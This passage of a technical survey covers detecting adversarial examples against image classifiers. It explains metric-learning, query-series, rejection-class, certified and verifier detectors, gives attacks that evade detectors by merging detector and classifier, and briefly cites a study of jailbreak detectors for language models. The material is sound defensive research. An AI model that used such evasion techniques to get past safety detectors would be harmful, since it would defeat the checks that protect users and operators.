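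$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m,\ 0\big)$$

where d is the distance between two representations and m is a margin. The loss falls to zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least m.

The supervised contrastive loss compares the anchor with every other image in the batch. If A is the set of those images and P the set of positives among them, the loss for one anchor is

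$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z_a\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in A}\exp(z_a\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

The vectors z usually have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A small temperature τ makes the loss depend mostly on the images most similar to the anchor.

Three points illustrate how the two losses behave: a clean truck at (1, 0), a clean bird at (0, 1), and an attacked truck at (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to the bird. The attacked truck is the anchor, the clean truck is the positive and the bird is the negative. If the distance d is one minus the cosine, the attacked truck is 0.4 from the clean truck and 0.2 from the bird. With a margin of 0.3, the triplet loss is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The contrastive loss with τ = 0.1 is −log(e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁸)), or about 2.13. The table shows how both losses change as training moves the attacked truck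 towards the clean one.

| Attacked truck | Triplet loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 2.13 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.001 |

At the last point, the triplet loss no longer moves the attacked truck, while the contrastive loss still pulls on it slightly.

Neither formula specifies which images count as positives. In this example the attacked truck has a clean truck as its positive, so training moves it back to its true class, which helps the classifier label it correctly. If the positive were another attacked image and the clean truck a negative, training would push the attacked truck away from the clean one, which would help a detector recognise the attack.

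### Pulling attacked images back to their class

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) chose the first option in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. They had seen much the same pattern on CIFAR-10 as Joe and colleagues later found on MNIST. In t-SNE plots of an undefended network, attacked images of trucks that the network mistook for birds lay in the middle of the clean bird images. After adversarial training, most were still inside the bird cluster.

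One method adds a triplet loss to adversarial training. The anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of its true class, and the negative is the closest clean image of another class in the batch. A random negative is often so far away that it already satisfies the margin, in which case the network learns nothing from it. The attack uses only the classification loss, which reduces computation.

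| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 20-step PGD with 20 random starts | Accuracy, momentum attack (MIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| With triplet loss, random negative | 81.0% | 45.6% | 49.6% |
| With triplet loss, closest negative | 86.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Using the closest negative raised accuracy by almost five points against both attacks but lowered it by about one point on clean images. With random negatives, the gain against PGD nearly vanished and clean accuracy fell by six points.

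Mao and colleagues also report that detection improved, with an AUC up to 6% higher than with earlier training methods, even though their loss moves attacked images closer to clean ones of their true class. Their plots suggest that detection improved because the attacked images that the network still mislabelled now lay at the edge of the wrong class instead of in its middle, which makes them easier for a detector to tell apart from clean images.

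Other triplet methods choose different comparisons. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) requires an altered image to stay closer to its original than to an image of the target class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet term for the opposite mistake, in which an attacker changes what the image shows and the network keeps the old label. An encoder trained only to ignore changes could become more prone to that mistake.

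Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, use a contrastive loss for a similar purpose. For each original image, the positives are two attacked versions, one from PGD and one from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the negatives come from other images. They then freeze the encoder and train only a linear layer to predict the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 0.03, accuracy under PGD rose from 15.6% to 68.7%. Under FGSM, an attack not used in training, it rose from 18.5% to 55.3%.

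The PGD accuracy reported in *C-LEAD* is probably too high. PGD should be the stronger attack, yet FGSM lowered accuracy more on all three trained networks. The untrained networks also kept between 12% and 16% accuracy under PGD, whereas Mao and colleagues reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% with seven steps of PGD. Both results suggest that the PGD attack in *C-LEAD* was weak. FGSM already reduces the trained ResNet-50 to 55.3% accuracy, so its accuracy against the best attack within the limit cannot be higher than that.

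Methods of this kind make adversarial examples harder to detect. If the encoder gave an altered image exactly the same representation as the original, the classifier would treat both alike, and a detector that used only the representation would have an AUC of 0.5. This would matter only to an operator who wants to know about attempted attacks as well as get the right label. In practice, the encoder removes only part of the difference between the two representations, so a detector may still catch some of the attacks that succeed.

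### Grouping examples by the attack that made them

A detector trained on one attack often misses others. To address this, *AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning to find which attacks resemble each other. Its loss ignores the image's class and counts two adversarial examples as positives if the same attack made them and as negatives otherwise. This gives each attack its own region, whereas cluster separation sends all successful attacks to one centre.

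They started with ten attacks and grouped them by how much their regions overlapped. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave three groups. The first contained FGSM, PGD and three variants with momentum or random changes to the input. The second contained BIM and two attacks that target the network's inner layers. The third contained the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, both of which look for small changes that cross the class boundary.

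The next step is to choose one attack from each group. The best combination has features that are widely spread and together resemble those of all ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination was BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DIM, a PGD variant. Peng and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each selected attack to tell its examples from clean images. The training also makes the features of each attack's examples resemble those of a mixture of all ten attacks, and penalizes the classifiers for disagreeing on that mixture. The detector uses both the image and a filtered version that keeps only fine detail, where the traces of an attack are usually strongest.

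They tested the detector on seven newer attacks not used in training, with perturbations limited to only 2/255 in the L-infinity norm. The table gives the average accuracy at telling clean from attacked images, where guessing would score about 50%. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Detector, with ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6% | 63.1% | 54.4% |
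| LID | 84.4% | 69.4% | 54.0% |
| Best competitor, trained on one attack | 87.9% | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| Best competitor, trained on the selected attacks | 92.7% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| AED-PADA | 94.7% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the advantage over the best competitor came from the choice of training attacks. When that competitor trained on the same selected attacks, the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 2.0. On SVHN, the gap stayed at about ten points.

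Peng and colleagues' elaborate selection of attacks improved accuracy only slightly. In the combinations they tested on CIFAR-10, taking one attack from each group gave an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 92.2% for taking all three from the same group. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 also worked fairly well on SVHN, another image collection, where it was 83.0% accurate.

The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between attacks. On SVHN, it was 99.7% for five of the seven attacks but 74.5% for APGD, a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The test sets hold 10,000 clean images and 10,000 from each attack. If each accuracy counts both kinds equally, the 99.7% results mean that the detector rejected very few clean images, so nearly all its errors on APGD were missed attacks, and it must have missed about half of the APGD images.

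All seven attacks were new to the detector, but none was adaptive.

### Prototypes learned from clean images

Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, avoid the choice of training attacks by using none. They also use no class labels. Their encoder learns from 50,000 clean ImageNet images with three losses:

- The first pulls together two altered versions of the same image, made with ordinary changes such as rotation or colour shifts, and pushes apart different images. For each image, training looks for the pair of changes that makes this hardest.
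- The second pulls each image towards a prototype, a typical image found where many representations lie close together, and away from other prototypes. It also adjusts for how tight each cluster is, so that all clusters end up similarly compact.
- The third keeps images that share a prototype distinguishable from one another.

The method assumes that an attack moves an image away from the prototypes of its correct class without making it look like a normal member of another class. The third loss is unusual for a method meant to make classes compact, but it improved the results. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the method recognised 90.4% of clean images and 82.8% of attacked ones when trained with the first two losses. Adding the third raised these figures to 93.8% and 86.8%. The results were 94.8% and 89.0% on CIFAR-10, and 91.7%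 and 85.6% on COCO.

All these figures are averages over seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The encoder was trained without adversarial examples, and all three image collections were new to it. DINOv2, the best ready-made encoder in the comparison, came close, with 92.5% and 82.8% on ImageNet-R, but it has more than twenty times as many parameters.

The method's advantage over supervised detectors is larger when the images differ from those used in training. When Li and colleagues trained the best supervised competitor on ImageNet-R, it caught 85.2% of attacked images from that dataset, compared with 87.9% for their own method. On CIFAR-10, which neither had trained on, the competitor caught 76.9% and their method caught 85.7%.

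These numbers are hard to compare with those of Joe and colleagues. A 93.8% success rate on clean images means the detector wrongly rejects about 6% of them, six times the false positive rate used for ASR-1. The paper also does not explain how the system uses a representation to decide whether an image is clean or attacked, so another team would have to invent this step.

The attacks were not adaptive, and at least one was poorly set up. PGD had a limit of 0.01 but a step size of 0.02, which is the full width of each value's allowed range. Every non-zero step therefore lands at one end of that range, and the attack cannot make fine adjustments.

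### Recognising a series of queries

An attacker who can only query a model usually has to submit many slightly different versions of one image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, look for this series instead of judging each image by itself. Their system stores the representation of every query from every user, and flags a new query x if it is too similar to any stored one:

$$\max_{j}\ \cos\big(E(x),E(x_j)\big) > \mu$$

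E is CLIP's image encoder, and the threshold μ is 0.95 for small images and 0.90 for larger ones. When the system flags a query, it can return its answer to the earlier query, so the attacker gains no new information.

They tuned the encoder on ImageNet with a contrastive loss so that it would produce similar features for different versions of the same image. They left CLIP's own parameters unchanged and trained 20 additional input vectors, known as prompt tokens. Half of the loss pulls together the features of two ordinary variations of an image, such as different crops. The other half does the same for two variations altered by PGD. Both halves use other images as negatives.

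This is close to what *C-LEAD* does, but here it helps detection. An encoder that ignores small changes makes it easy to see that two queries are versions of the same picture, even though it's harder to tell that a single image has been altered.

Wang and colleagues tested the system against seven query attacks on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 90% of images on average and often needed thousands of queries. None succeeded against the system, which detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. Blacklight, an earlier system that compares hashes (short codes computed from the pixels), detected 49% within three queries and 50% within five.

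Unlike the detectors of Peng and Li, *AdvQDet* was tested against informed attackers. The first used OARS, a published strategy that varies the size of its steps and discards queries that the defence rejects. OARS raised the average success rate against Blacklight to 87%, but the rate stayed at 0% against *AdvQDet*, which needed about three queries to detect the attack. The second attacker knew that the system used CLIP and ran ten steps of PGD on CLIP between queries to make the queries look different. The third did the same with full access to the tuned encoder. This lowered the similarity between queries somewhat, but for both attackers it still exceeded the threshold within the first five queries.

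These results are stronger than those for any other detector in this section, but the problem is easier. The attacker still could not see inside the classifier, and had to keep each query close to the original image while making it look different from all earlier queries. The three measures in the main tests also leave out false alarms, which may occur when ordinary users send near-duplicates, such as several frames of a video. Returning the earlier answer limits the harm, since it will often be right for the new image too.

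Storage and search demands also grow with the number of users. By the paper's estimate, storing representations of 100 queries from each of a million users would require 191 GB. Searching one million representations took 2.6 to 8.3 milliseconds. At the same speed, searching all 100 million would take 0.26 to 0.83 seconds, unless the operator used an index to narrow the search.

The system cannot stop a transfer attack, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker submits only the finished image, which may not resemble any earlier query.

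## Adding a rejection output or a separate verifier

Most of the methods above shape the representation and then use a distance or a threshold to decide whether an input is adversarial. A more direct approach is to train a network to make that decision. This can be the classifier, with an extra "reject" output, or a second network that runs beside it. The choice of design has mattered less than the choice of attacks used in training.

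### An extra class for adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added an outlier class to an MNIST classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it on its own training images, then trained a new one on batches of two-thirds clean images with their usual labels and one-third attacked images labeled "outlier". The new classifier rejected about 0.5% of clean test images, and its accuracy on clean images was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original.

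The new classifier, which has an added outlier class, caught at least 99.8% of FGSM images and 84% of images from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Both attacks used the new classifier's own gradients, but FGSM is badly suited to evading the outlier class because it only raises the loss on the true label, and moving an image into the outlier class also raises that loss. JSMA targeted wrong classes other than the outlier class, and 16% of its images were classified as one.

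Detection also depended heavily on the attack used in training. A classifier trained only on JSMA images caught 97% of FGSM images at a perturbation limit of 0.275, but one trained only on FGSM images caught just 10% of JSMA images. On a dataset of Android apps used for malware detection, training against FGSM made no difference, and training against JSMA only raised the average number of features the attacker had to change from 2.3 to 5.8.

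Carlini and Wagner retrained this defence with examples from their own attack. It then caught 98.5% of the MNIST images that the same attack had made against the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 it had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacked ones. When they attacked the defended MNIST classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Their attack treated the outlier class as one more class whose score had to stay below the target's. An attacker without access to the defended network could train a similar one on other data and transfer the attack, which worked 98% of the time. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in a footnote, but note that such attacks need more computation.

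### A small detector beside the classifier

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attached a small detector to an inner layer of a frozen classifier and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

They then gave the attacker access to the detector. The attack follows two gradients at once:

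$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}})+\sigma\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}})\big]\Big)$$

L_cls is the classifier's loss on the true label, and L_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". The weight σ ranges from 0, where the attack uses only L_cls, to 1, where it uses only L_det. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, changes of only 1/255 were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing.

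A separate detector gives no more protection here than an extra class, because an attacker can merge the two networks into one. Carlini and Wagner did this by giving the imaginary class "adversarial" the score

$$\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j g_j(x)$$

where D(x) is positive if the detector rejects the image and g_j is the classifier's score for class j. Suppose the highest class score is 10. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 5 and loses. The attacker can now run an ordinary targeted attack on the merged network. Against the detector of Metzen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this raised the average L2 size of the change from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

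These detectors had learned to recognise the images that a particular attack produces. Many other images within the perturbation limit also fool the classifier, but the training set contained none of them. That choice of training images is enough to explain the failures, though Joe and colleagues attribute them to the softmax probabilities that such detectors compute.

Metzen and colleagues proposed a remedy that later work has adopted. For every training batch, they generated new attacks on the current detector, each time with a random σ between 0 and 1. This detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ they tested. That is much better than guessing, but a detector that caught 70% of attacked images and rejected 30% of clean ones would also be 70% accurate. The attacks in the test were also limited to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. Carlini and Wagner attacked only the version trained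 on fixed attacks, so their result does not show how well this one would do.

### Certified rejection

A detector can also come with a proof that no attack within the limit will succeed on a given image. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained a classifier with a rejection class to provide such proofs at limits of 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They argue that a detector's performance needs to be verifiable because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors.

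Let y be the true class, a the rejection class and g_i the score of class i. The system is safe on an image x if, for every wrong class k,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\max\big(g_y(x+\delta),\,g_a(x+\delta)\big)-g_k(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ 0$$

The condition holds if either the true class or the rejection class scores at least as high as every wrong class, whatever the attacker does. A network that rejects every input also meets this condition, so a certified result means little without the network's accuracy on clean inputs.

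Computing the minimum exactly takes too long for large networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower bound instead. It starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each input value and works out, layer by layer, the interval in which each neuron's output must lie. For example, if a neuron doubles an input between 0.4 and 0.6 and subtracts another between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

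At the last layer, every class has an interval of possible scores. Suppose these are 1.0 to 3.0 for the true class, 0.5 to 1.5 for a wrong class and 1.6 to 2.4 for rejection. The true class might score 1.0 while the wrong one scores 1.5, so without the rejection class we can't prove that the wrong class never wins. Adding the rejection class makes the proof succeed, because rejection always scores at least 1.6, which is more than the wrong class can reach. On the clean image, the scores might be 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so the network still gives the right label.

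The intervals are often wider than necessary, because IBP ignores the connections between neurons. If two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP only concludes that it lies between −1 and 1. The errors accumulate from layer to layer. A network therefore has to be trained with these bounds in mind before IBP can prove much about it. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe the training loss, which for one image is

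$$\max_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta,y)\;+\;\lambda_1\max_{\delta}\,\min\big\{\ell(x+\delta,y),\,\ell(x+\delta,a)\big\}\;+\;\lambda_2\,\ell(x,y)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second is small if, under the worst change, the network either gives the right label or rejects. The third rewards correct labels on clean images. IBP supplies the bounds for the two maximums.

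The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between clean accuracy and certified robustness. Clean accuracy drops sharply because training has to keep the intervals narrow, which stops the network from using fine detail that would help it classify. Networks trained with IBP at 8/255 typically label only about half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

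The share of test images that are certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy with rejection, while accuracy under PGD is an upper bound. The proof covers only the stated norm and perturbation limit.

### Several rejection classes

Baharlouei and colleagues argue that the adversarial images around a clean image may be too varied for one rejection class to cover, so they use several. They certify an image if the highest score among the true and rejection classes is at least as high as every wrong class's score. Adding a layer to merge the rejection classes into one would give an equivalent network but loosen the bounds. In an example with 400 data points, IBP certified 14 points through one of two rejection classes and failed on 13. With one rejection class and an extra layer, it certified 8 through rejection and failed on 21.

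Adding rejection classes alone did not help, because training assigned all the adversarial examples to a few of them and left the rest unused. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy and add a term to the loss that balances the use of the classes. They report that this raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST compared with a single rejection class, while maintaining clean accuracy.

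Their argument applies only partly to cluster separation, whose distance rule also catches images that do not land near the adversarial centre. With a rejection class, an image assigned to neither the true class nor the rejection class gets a wrong label.

### Training a detector against attacks on itself

Adversarial training can be applied to the detector instead of the classifier. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. The classifier f stays fixed, and the detector D is a separate image network with two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". They write its training as a min-max problem over the detector's parameters φ:

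$$\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ L(f(x+\delta),y)+L(D_\varphi(x+\delta),\text{adv})\Big]$$

The attacker raises both losses so that the classifier mislabels the image and the detector labels it benign. The defender can change only the detector's loss. As written, the formula has no term for clean images, so the detector could label every image adversarial without penalty. The published algorithm avoids this by training on batches that are half clean and half attacked.

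The attacker's two goals can conflict, because a step that fools the classifier may trigger the detector. Lapid and colleagues therefore used two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues designed for this problem in 2021. At each step, SPGD works only on a goal it has not yet reached, while OPGD removes the part of the step that would interfere with the other goal. Lapid and colleagues trained the detectors for 20 epochs on ordinary PGD images, then for 20 more on OPGD images with changes of up to 16/255.

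After the first stage, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. The table gives the results for four of the six detectors on CIFAR-10 under OPGD, with success rates at a 5% FPR threshold.

| Detector network | AUC, before RADAR | AUC, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 97% | 4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 37% | 0% |
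| ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 96% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 81% | 0% |

The "before" columns again show that training on fixed attacks helps little. The "after" columns are harder to believe because, if they held against every attack, they would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 earlier detectors had the same implication.

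The paper's tests suggest that the attack was too weak. Lapid and colleagues report that detection generally improved as the perturbation limit grew, and that attack success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reached up to 17% when they varied the limit. But an attacker allowed to change each value by up to 16/255 can also change it by less, so a larger limit can never make the best attack worse. If attacks succeed more often at a smaller limit, the attack at the larger limit is failing to find some adversarial examples.

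The attack also took steps of 0.03, almost half the limit of 16/255, so it could make only coarse adjustments. Its loss stopped falling after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as resistance in the detector, but hidden gradients could also cause it.

A detector set to a 5% false positive rate rejects one clean image in twenty, although Lapid and colleagues write that their method involves no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy because it doesn't alter the classifier. In a comparison with other defences, they report a "robust accuracy" of 99.8% for RADAR on attacks of up to 8/255. This can't be robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10, because none of their classifiers labels more than 94.2% of clean images correctly on that dataset.

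### A verifier that checks the classifier's answer

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also keeps the classifier fixed, but its second network, a verifier, predicts the image's class rather than whether the image is adversarial. The system rejects the image if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier predicted.

They train the classifier f in the ordinary way and copy it to create the verifier v. From then on only the verifier changes. For each training image x with true class y, they choose a wrong class r and run seven steps of PGD, with a limit of 8/255, to find an altered image x′ that minimizes

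$$\ell(f(x'),r)\;-\;\ell(v(x'),y)\;+\;0.05\,S(x',r)$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class r. The second pushes the verifier away from the true class. The third makes the image resemble class r inside the classifier, using what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they select up to 256 values from the classifier's later layers that best distinguish real images of that class from successful attacks aimed at it, and record the typical size and spread of each. S is small when the altered image's values are typical of class r and closer to that class than to any other.

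The verifier then trains on the clean image and the altered one, both with the true label:

$$\ell(v(x),y)\;+\;1.5\,\ell(v(x'),y)\;+\;0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,v(x)\big)$$

The cross-entropy here uses slightly softened labels. The last term, known as distillation, penalizes the verifier when its probabilities on clean images differ from the classifier's. The verifier is thus an adversarially trained classifier, but the attacks used to train it must also fool another network. Successful attacks keep their true label, as in L-Ben.

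The training attack only approximates an attack on the detector. If the classifier labels an altered ship as a truck and the verifier labels it as a bird, the attack has achieved its first two aims, but the system would still reject the image. To evade detection, the attacker needs the verifier to support the label "truck".

After training, the system discards the signatures. If the classifier predicts class c, the suspicion score is one minus the verifier's probability for c. Each class has its own threshold, the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images that the classifier assigns to that class. Suppose the threshold for trucks is 0.80. If the classifier labels an altered ship as a truck and the verifier's probability for truck is 15%, the score is 0.85 and the system rejects the image. If that probability is 25%, the score is 0.75 and the system accepts the image, even if the verifier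 gives ship a higher probability.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 93.0% accurate, and the detector rejected 5.6% of clean images. The next table gives the results, averaged over three training runs, under targeted attacks by an attacker who knew about the verifier. The last column is the share of attacks successful against the classifier that the detector accepted, with its thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

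| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 80.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 51.3% |
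| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 37.6% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe both APGD and a third L-infinity attack, which gave nearly the same results, as unseen in training. But APGD is a form of PGD, and the third attack ends with 80 steps of PGD against the verifier, so the similar results are weak evidence about attacks that differ substantially from PGD.

The L2 results are a better test of that. On CIFAR-10, the changes used in training had an L2 length of at most 1.74, while those made by the L2 attack could be as long as 3.0. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 5.2. This may be why the verifier did so much better against the L2 attack on STL-10.

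The verifier's clean accuracy helps explain why so many L-infinity attacks get through. On a balanced set of 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier labelled 93.4% correctly and the verifier 85.7%, so the classifier must be right and the verifier wrong on at least 7.7% of clean images. A detector that rejects only 5.6% therefore has to accept some images for which the verifier scores a different class from the classifier's highest. An attacker only needs to raise the verifier's score for the wrong class enough for the detector to accept the image, even if another class still scores higher.

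In a rough comparison, the verifier does worse than the detectors that Joe and colleagues tested. Out of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier labels 930 correctly, and the verifier accepts about 921 of those at 1% FPR. It then catches 21.5% of the attacks, so about 200 images remain protected. The same calculation for targeted PGD at nearly the same limit gives about 670 for cluster separation and 730 for TRADES. The networks and the choice of target classes differed, but Joe and colleagues used far more attack steps, which should have made their test harder. The verifier's advantage is that the system keeps an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the images it accepts.

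### Adaptive training or feature guidance

The verifier looks much better in the paper's own comparison, because the paper compares it only with scores computed from an ordinary classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each of these scores directly on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255.

| Detector | AUC | Successful attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| Logistic regression on inner activations | 3.0% | 98.0% |
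| Highest class probability | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Energy (combines all class scores) | 1.9% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, diagonal covariance | 0.6% | 100.0% |

None of the four competitors was trained against attacks on itself. The comparison includes no adversarially trained classifier, so it cannot show whether a separate verifier is better than such a classifier alone.

The ablations suggest that the verifier depends heavily on adaptive training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing it cut the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the share of successful attacks accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing distillation left the AUC about the same but lowered the verifier's clean accuracy.

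Removing the signature term, which makes the training attacks resemble the target class, improved detection. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the AUC under PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2% and the share of attacks accepted fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. On SVHN, the AUC rose by five points. About 95% of L2 attacks still got through on both datasets. The signature term improved the verifier's clean accuracy, mainly on CIFAR-10. A single run with another network, DenseNet121, showed the same pattern.

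A likely explanation is that the signature term weakens the training attack. An attack that must also imitate the target class's activations has fewer ways to fool the verifier. Training against weaker attacks usually gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, as happened here.

In this design, adaptive training accounts for almost all of the protection, and feature guidance slightly reduces it. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and would remain nearly a copy without altered images in its training, so an attack that fools one would fool the other, and an AUC near zero would be expected. That result would not show that the training attacks have to target the verifier, since ordinary adversarial training might have done as well. The evidence for targeting the detector comes from Metzen and colleagues and from RADAR, whose detectors failed when trained on fixed attacks and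 improved when trained on attacks against themselves.

The result for feature guidance is even harder to generalise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried only one weight, 0.05, besides zero. They used features to steer the training attacks, whereas Joe and colleagues used them to arrange the verifier's representations. On CIFAR-10, Joe and colleagues' adversarial cluster lowered the success ratio in all ten PGD tests, compared with a version that had the same kind of adaptive training without the cluster. Feature guidance could therefore help in one role and hurt in the other. Testing this would require training the same network against the same attacks, with and without an adversarial cluster and with and without the signature term, and then testing all four versions under L-infinity and L2 attacks.

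## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A measured attack success ratio is a lower bound on what a stronger attack could achieve, so a detector may look strong because the attack on it was weak. In 2022 Tramèr noted that detectors had no evaluation guidelines or benchmarks comparable to those for robust classifiers, which made new claims hard to judge. A sound evaluation follows the steps below in order, and a reviewer can check a paper against them.

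### Fix the thresholds on held-out clean data

The evaluators first freeze the classifier, the detector and everything else that affects the score. They then set the thresholds using clean images that played no part in training and will play none in the final test. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give an exact rule. Sort the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold:

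$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here α is the intended false positive rate (FPR). With 999 images and an α of 1%, k is 990, and the detector rejects anything that scores above the 990th image. The rule keeps the average FPR at or below α, as long as future clean inputs resemble the images used to set the threshold. With fewer than 99 images, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold gives this guarantee at 1%. A detector with one threshold per class, such as cluster separation, therefore needs at least 99 clean images for each class.

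The next step is to measure the FPR on a second set of clean images. Yun and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a 5% FPR on 5,000 clean images, and it rejected 5.58% of another 5,000. The estimate is less certain when the set is smaller. If a detector rejects 10 of 1,000 clean images, its true FPR could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The error can be much larger when the inputs come from a different source. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Most of these detectors also use a network's internal representations. They set thresholds for one detector, MTK, to give a 5% FPR on curated harmless prompts, but its FPR on prompts from real users was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Yun and colleagues also saw too many false alarms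 on shifted images, but resetting the threshold on clean images of the new kind brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

### Decide which images count

The test should include only images that the system classified correctly and accepted before the attack. An image that the classifier already mislabels doesn't need an attack to cause an error, and if the detector already rejects an image, including it would count a false alarm as a successful defence.

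Papers divide by different totals when they calculate an attack's success rate, so their rates are not always comparable. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the detector rejects 9 of those, leaving 891. An attack alters the 891 images and fools the classifier on 800 of them, and the detector accepts 400 of those 800. The success rate is 50% if a paper divides by 800, but about 45% if it divides by 891.

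- Joe and colleagues would report an ASR-1 of 400/891, or 0.45.
- Yun and colleagues divide by all correctly classified images. If the attack fails on the 9 rejected ones, this gives 400/900, or 0.44.
- Vashagh and Razavi-Far divide by the attacks that fooled the classifier, which gives 400/800, or 0.50.

The last measure does not account for the classifier's robustness. If the attack had fooled the classifier on only 100 images and the detector had accepted 50 of them, the measure would still be 0.50, although ASR-1 would be 0.06.

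### Attack the classifier and the detector together

The attacker needs a single altered image x′ that gets a wrong label and has a score no higher than the threshold. The usual joint attack maximizes the classification loss minus the detector's score s, as in the simple form given earlier, but with a weight λ on the score:

$$L(f(x'),y) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

In a targeted attack, the first term becomes −L(f(x′), t), where t is the class the attacker wants. The detector rejects the altered images if λ is too small, and the classifier still labels them correctly if λ is too large. The right value depends on the scale of the score, so evaluators should try several. For example, if the loss is about 2 and the score about 500, an attack with a λ of 1 would mostly optimize the score and do little to fool the classifier.

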